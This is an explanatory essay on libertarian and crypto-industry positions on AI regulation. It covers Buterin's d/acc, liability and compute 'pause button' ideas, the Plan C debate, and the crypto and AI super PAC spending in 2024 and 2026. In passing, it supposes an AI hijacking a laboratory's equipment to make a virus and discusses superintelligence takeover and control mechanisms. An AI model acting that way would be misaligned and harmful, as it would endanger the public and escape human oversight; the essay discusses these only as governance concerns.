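Even people who want to halt the most advanced AI can leave open weights alone for now. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post by danielms (2026), argues that current open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and that the smaller laboratories using them lack the computing power to try. The writer works for a company that serves open models, but the argument is sound for current models. A compute limit that applied to everyone would stop open and closed developers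 at the same point, without a separate rule about publishing weights.

It would not prevent misuse of models below that point. Users can strip the safeguards out of a published model, and a model far short of superintelligence might still help someone make a biological weapon. A libertarian can reasonably ask for evidence that a particular model gives such help before anyone bans its release, but evidence found after release comes too late.

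### Defensive acceleration

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, described social media polls asking whether people would rather give somebody a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or delay it for ten years. He ran the polls on three platforms with three possible monopolists, and delay won overwhelmingly every time. His followers are not a random sample, but many people who dislike regulation evidently dislike monopoly more.

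Buterin would rather avoid the choice by speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power, a programme he calls d/acc. The d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He thinks delay does great harm, and that too many plans to save the world rely on giving a few people extreme power and hoping they use it wisely. He argues that freedom survives more easily where defence is easy. Switzerland could give so much power to its cantons partly because mountains protected it, whereas people on open plains needed a strong ruler or soon came under one.

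Buterin divides defence into four kinds:

- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions.
- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as the Starlink satellite internet service that Ukraine has used during the war.
- Cyber defence includes cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
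- Informational defence includes Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve.

Good defences appeal to libertarians because they leave less for the state to do. In a later essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends without any mandates. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and better ventilation halves that to 1.5. Suppose also that 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home when infected, and so pass on two thirds less virus. The number then falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, even if the other 40 per cent take no precautions.

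Some of this work has already begun. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021, has paid for air-quality testing, vaccine research and early detection of epidemics, on condition that the results are open source. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has run a programme for founders of companies building defensive technology. Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a day of d/acc talks in November 2024. Its *d/acc closing panel* (2024) included Buterin, Robin Hanson and the economist Eli Dourado.

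Defensive technology is hard to fund because its benefits, such as clean air and secure software, also reach people who never pay for them. Buterin has spent years designing ways for crypto communities to fund such things. Gitcoin Grants, which adds matching money to small donations, once tried letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated it. Buterin concluded from this that decentralised groups find it very hard to respond to things that harm others, and that even democratic organisations often leave those decisions to a central board. Deciding whether to stop a dangerous AI would raise the same difficulty.

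Accelerationists object to steering technology. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, sees growth in intelligence and energy use as the natural direction of life, and fears that anyone with the power to slow AI will end up controlling it. Buterin agrees with e/acc that US drug regulators are far too cautious. But he points out that the ozone layer recovered because governments acted together, and that solar power became cheap because people spent decades working on it. The ozone example is awkward for libertarians, since the Montreal Protocol worked by restricting chemicals. Buterin also doubts the enthusiasm for American weapons among e/acc supporters, who seem to assume that America will always be on the right side.

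In his 2025 essay, Buterin adds that a decentralised version of e/acc could prevent dictatorship by one particular group and still leave attackers with the advantage. Frightened people would then turn to a protector, who might never give up power. Thiel fears the same outcome but blames the people who warn of danger. If Buterin is right, building whatever sells could lead to that outcome as easily as the warnings could.

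The most serious doubt about d/acc is whether any defence would hold against a superintelligence. Buterin writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes. People had years to work out how to deal with smog and acid rain, but they would not have that time against a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone.

Spreading defensive AI widely also works only if nobody gets too far ahead. Buterin explained this to 80,000 Hours by comparing two kinds of growth. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 20 per cent ahead stays 20 per cent ahead, and the others can combine against it. But if better AIs also improve faster, so that capability x grows at the rate x², the same head start widens. By the time the weaker AI is five times as capable as it was at the start, the stronger one is six times as capable as the weaker one. A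 sudden discovery could open such a gap immediately.

D/acc would still be useful. Vaccines and secure computers would help against terrorists, ordinary hackers and AIs well short of superintelligence, and they need very little coercion. But Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence could be only a few years away, which might not leave enough time to build the defences. That criticism persuaded him to say which laws he would accept.

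### Transparency and private governance

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers test models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have held them liable if they took too little care. Many critics called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed because the threshold was so high, but he thought the bill was tied too closely to the technology of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's threshold.

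Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, arguing that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. But later in 2024 he and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an article for *TIME* calling on leading developers to disclose important new capabilities, say what goals they train their models to follow, publish their safety reasoning and protect whistleblowers. In 2025 Ball praised the restraint of SB 53, the California transparency rule that succeeded the vetoed bill. Though still not enthusiastic about regulators, he had accepted a rule aimed at developers, provided it made them publish information and left them free to build.

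Ball has also proposed a system of private governance. The state would license private bodies to set safety standards, and AI developers could choose to join one. Developers that met its standards would gain some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing bodies might adapt faster than a single agency, but they might also compete to be lenient, since developers would choose their own inspectors. The state would then have to notice which bodies were too lenient and withdraw their licences. Another drawback for libertarians is that people harmed by a certified model could lose their claim for compensation.

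Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more willing to single out the biggest developers. In 2023 he called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. His "Ninety-five Theses on AI" (2024) dismisses most proposed AI regulation as ill-conceived or premature, but supports close government monitoring of the leading laboratories. He accepts thresholds based on training computation as a temporary way to identify them. He argues that regulating only the uses of AI sounds friendlier to markets but reaches much further, as the European Union's AI Act does. He has a point, since a rule about using AI in hiring applies to almost every employer, while a rule about frontier training applies to a few very rich companies.

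A transparency rule makes it harder for a company to hide a danger and gives courts, journalists and customers evidence they can use. But it doesn't stop a company from publishing an alarming report and then carrying on as before.

### Buterin's liability rules

Buterin favours making people liable for the harm their AI causes, because liability covers any kind of harm and does not depend on today's technology. He would start with users, since they decide what an AI does. Users who had to pay for an AI's actions would prefer tools that keep checking what the user wants over agents that pursue their own goals. But users may be anonymous or unable to pay, so he would also make the companies that build AI or offer it as a service liable.

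His most original suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a catastrophe. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would owe damages too. That would give thousands of organisations a reason to improve their security. A strict libertarian would object that the laboratory is also a victim. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only owners who were careless with dangerous equipment, just as the law might hold someone liable for leaving explosives in an unlocked shed.

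Liability has the same gap as apocalypse insurance, since nobody can sue after extinction. Buterin adds that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. It should work best against smaller harms, where someone is left to sue and the defendant can pay.

### An emergency brake on computing

If liability looked too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. The cut would follow warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence had begun to do things that risked catastrophe. Until then, developers could carry on. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that it would be better to build such a "pause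 button".

If the world's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, a 90 per cent cut would return it to its level about 20 months earlier, and a 99 per cent cut to its level about 40 months earlier. AI itself would be set back less, because the better algorithms discovered in the meantime would remain.

Buterin's preferred mechanism works like a crypto wallet that needs several signatures. Manufacturers would put a secure component in industrial AI chips, but not in consumer devices. A chip would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's, or exempt an army. This answers a common libertarian complaint that governments exempt themselves from their own rules.

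But any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, or by accidentally failing to. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make unplanned shutdowns much rarer, but then one cautious body could no longer force a shutdown by itself. Buterin chose a system that switches AI off when any signature is missing, which makes sense if he is right about the danger but would be very expensive if he is wrong.

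He acknowledges that the pause would only work for a while, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, he writes. The pause would have to give people time to build defences, and he hopes that a year of work with wartime urgency could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

### Racing ahead for safety

Some people who worry about AI would rather trust a careful company than an international body. Alexander's first choice is a long global pause, but in *Against SURA* (2026) he defends a fallback he calls Plan C. If no pause comes, he argues, the AI companies that care most about safety should build as large a lead as they can. Just before superintelligence, they should stop together, use the lead to make their AI safe, and release it at the last moment before a reckless rival overtakes them. He opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally,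 Raise Awareness"), which holds that these companies should stop now whatever their rivals do and that their employees should quit.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects Plan C. He thinks it amounts in practice to the same thing as the nationalist case for winning the AI race, since both sides believe they are the good guys and must therefore get there first. He appeals to a principle from Alexander's older essays, that people should fight only with methods they would be happy for everyone to use. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also argues that if several laboratories followed Plan C, each could see the others' decisions as dangerous, which would lead to an arms race.

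Plan C needs no new law, so a libertarian who objects only to state coercion might prefer it to the emergency brake. But it could give a few executives more power over other people than any regulator has, without those people's consent. Buterin's objection is strong for anyone concerned mainly about unaccountable power. It does less to answer Alexander's practical question of what careful companies should do if everyone else keeps racing, since dropping out could leave the race to people who worry less.

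Buterin now supports international oversight that is less centralised than a single world agency. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he wants open models, widely shared defences, cryptographic checks and supervision across borders. It also describes his proposed "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a powerful model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model. The sandbox is hard to reconcile with his sympathy for open weights, since splitting a model achieves nothing once anyone can download it. He could have both only if somebody decided which models were too dangerous to publish, and that decision would be a form of licensing.

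## Which side have crypto money and political influence backed?

Crypto money has funded both sides of the debate over AI. In 2021 and 2022, Buterin and the crypto exchange FTX gave large sums to people working on AI safety. Since 2025, some of crypto's biggest investors have financed election campaigns against strict AI laws, a tactic the crypto industry had already used against its own critics.

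### Gifts to AI safety

Buterin's windfall of Shiba Inu coins, which led to Balvi, also funded his gift to the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. InfluenceWatch values the gift at $665.8 million, based on the tokens' price in 2021. Selling a huge holding of a memecoin drives its price down, so that figure is a poor guide to how many dollars the institute could raise.

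Buterin attached no conditions to the gift. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, he is its "largest donor by far" but has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The page also says that part of the gift serves as an endowment. The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. At that rate, $665.8 million would last about 14 years even without investment returns.

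Buterin's 2021 donation could pay for AI campaigns into the 2030s, even if he comes to disagree with them. He and Tegmark already differ on policy, with Tegmark favouring licensing and Buterin preferring liability and an emergency brake.

FTX's charitable foundation launched its Future Fund in late February 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. About $20 million of this went to 76 AI projects, less than the fund spent on preventing pandemics and other catastrophes. Most of the AI grants the fund singled out were for research and training. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, and up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine-learning safety. The Federation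 of American Scientists received $1 million to work on AI policy and skilled immigration, but the fund was not mainly a lobby for regulation.

The fund's method might have appealed to libertarians, although all the money came from one source. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars because it believed they knew of good projects its staff would miss. Staff usually approved the outsiders' choices within 72 hours.

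That source failed in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been using customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter, saying they were "devastated" that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

Grantees that had received FTX money had to decide whether to keep it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, had received $1.25 million. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law said. By 2024, ARC had returned it, less legal and administrative expenses. The decision was fairly easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and had other donors. The choice was harder for groups that had already spent theirs. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers eventually recovered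 about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits across many causes, without going to court.

Some estimates put FTX's support for AI groups above $530 million, but about $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic rather than a donation to AI safety. Anthropic has since, however, become an important backer of campaign groups that favour regulation.

### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake is a crypto industry super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It registered in 2023 and works with two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake* lists the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz among the largest donors to all three. When crypto super PACs had raised $102 million for the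 2024 elections, Public Citizen calculated in *Cryptobros United* that more than half had come directly from companies.

Fairshake spent heavily against a few opponents and rewarded allies in both parties. In California's Senate primary, it spent more than $10 million against the Democrat Katie Porter, who lost. It reportedly opposed her because it saw her as a potential ally of Elizabeth Warren. In Ohio, Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* The industry also spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both won.

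Fortune (2024) noted that the advertisements in crucial races didn't mention crypto. They didn't have to, because the strategy required only that politicians know who had paid for them. A senator who saw Brown lose might vote for a crypto bill even if no voter in the state cared about it. But the results don't show how many races the money decided, because Porter and Brown might have lost anyway.

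### The AI industry copies the method

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and advocacy groups, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In its launch statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain "global AI superiority". It wants light regulation and one national set of rules.

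Leading the Future resembled Fairshake by design. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman since 2023, as one of the new network's two leaders. The network also planned to publish scorecards of candidates, as the Coinbase-founded group Stand With Crypto had done. Another shared donor was the investor Ron Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in 2024 over its attack on Brown. A year later, he was helping to fund Leading the Future alongside Andreessen Horowitz.

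Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has one arm for each party.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. So companies that might benefit from AI laws also fund the campaign for them, and Andreessen's warning about bootleggers applies to both networks.

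The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future at most helped one supporter of regulation beat another.

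A critic of Leading the Future told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that its attacks had backfired and brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but Public First's $15 million must also have helped him. Asked about the defeat, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

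### The 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Crypto groups spent $170.5 million of this and AI groups spent $79 million, according to Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). The crypto groups mainly sought favourable laws for crypto, and the AI figure includes both Leading the Future and Public First, so the total does not measure opposition to AI regulation.

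Other totals count money raised as well as money spent. Eight months before the election, White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* found that the crypto industry had put at least $288 million toward the midterms. Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) puts the groups' funds at roughly $260 million.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
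| At least $288 million | Crypto money moved toward the midterms | White |
| About $260 million | War chest of the crypto groups | Grigera Naón |
| $170.5 million | Crypto super PAC spending on 100 seats | White |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending on 68 seats, for and against stronger rules | White |

Fairshake's most expensive race was again in Ohio, where Brown was trying to return to the Senate two years after Fairshake took credit for removing him. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million opposing Brown, but Brown won.

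A Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Her groups add up to 92 races, so the two counts don't match exactly. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

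Ten out of 18 is little better than chance, though some of those candidates might have done worse without the money. The industry did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive races went toward backing winners. Fairshake lost three out of four competitive general elections. It had mostly backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

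The AI groups' largest general-election loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Outside the general election, Public First lost far more on Bores.

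Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own side had a mixed record:

- In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel.
- In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance, a separate group that wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout. Leading the Future had supported her in the primary, and she lost the general election.
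- In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in his Republican primary, but he lost in November.

Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races lost, so the party's bad year explains at least part of the result. Voters were also angry about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, describes that anger as a factor in key races. That anger is not the same as support for AI safety laws, because someone can oppose a data centre over its electricity use and have no view on superintelligence.

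Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sam Altman, whose colleague Brockman was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

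### David Sacks and federal preemption

Crypto investors have also had influence inside the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Peter Thiel, became President Trump's "AI and crypto czar" in 2025. An article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) names him as the main author of Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The order told federal officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026).

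Sacks's main argument is about China. In June 2026, he warned that the United States could lose its narrow lead in AI by regulating too heavily, according to BanklessTimes' *David Sacks* (2026). This is a serious objection to a rule that slows only American developers. It is much weaker against a transparency rule, because publishing a safety plan takes little time away from building models, and it doesn't apply to a treaty that also binds China.

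Trump made the argument as he signed the order, saying, "We have to be unified. China is unified." He added that China has only one vote, President Xi's. His version of the argument should worry libertarians, who normally see one-man rule as a reason not to copy a country.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, normally requires an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future wants Congress to try again to preempt state AI laws.

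Preemption sets two libertarian commitments against each other. The first is free trade within the country. A developer cannot easily build a different model for every state, so the strictest large state may end up making rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Fifty sets of paperwork would also hurt small companies most, unless the laws covered only the largest developers.

The second commitment is to keep power close to the people it affects. If states can choose their own laws, they can learn from one another's mistakes, and people and companies can leave a state that regulates badly. Under national rules, moving to another state doesn't help. Those rules may also become stricter after the next election, and no state would be free to try lighter ones. Federal regulation has not always been light so far, as the federal order to withhold Anthropic's Fable 5 from foreigners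 showed.

Some Republicans have sided with the states. The White House pressed one of them, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported in June 2026 that he had defied the administration on AI safety for months and still won his race for the state Senate.

Much therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A national transparency rule could spare developers from having to follow different laws in each state and still give the public some information. Banning state laws without replacing them would leave developers freer, but it would also use federal power to stop states from protecting bystanders, one of the few jobs most libertarians accept for government.

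### Whose views does the money represent?

Neither side's spending is strong evidence of what ordinary crypto holders want, because a few companies and very rich people chose where the money went. Buterin's gift alone, at its 2021 value, was more than two and a half times what the crypto and AI super PACs spent in total on the 2026 elections. Coinbase once spoke of a potential bloc of 50 million crypto voters, but Fortune doubted that even a single "crypto voter" existed, and a campaign whose advertisements never mention crypto cannot show that such voters exist.

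Even people who made their fortunes from the same company disagree. Ripple is one of Fairshake's main donors, while its co-founder Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused mainly on regulating AI. The PAC spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his Colorado primary.

No one appears to have published a poll of crypto holders or libertarians on AI regulation. Buterin's polls of his own followers come closest, but he didn't ask them about any law.
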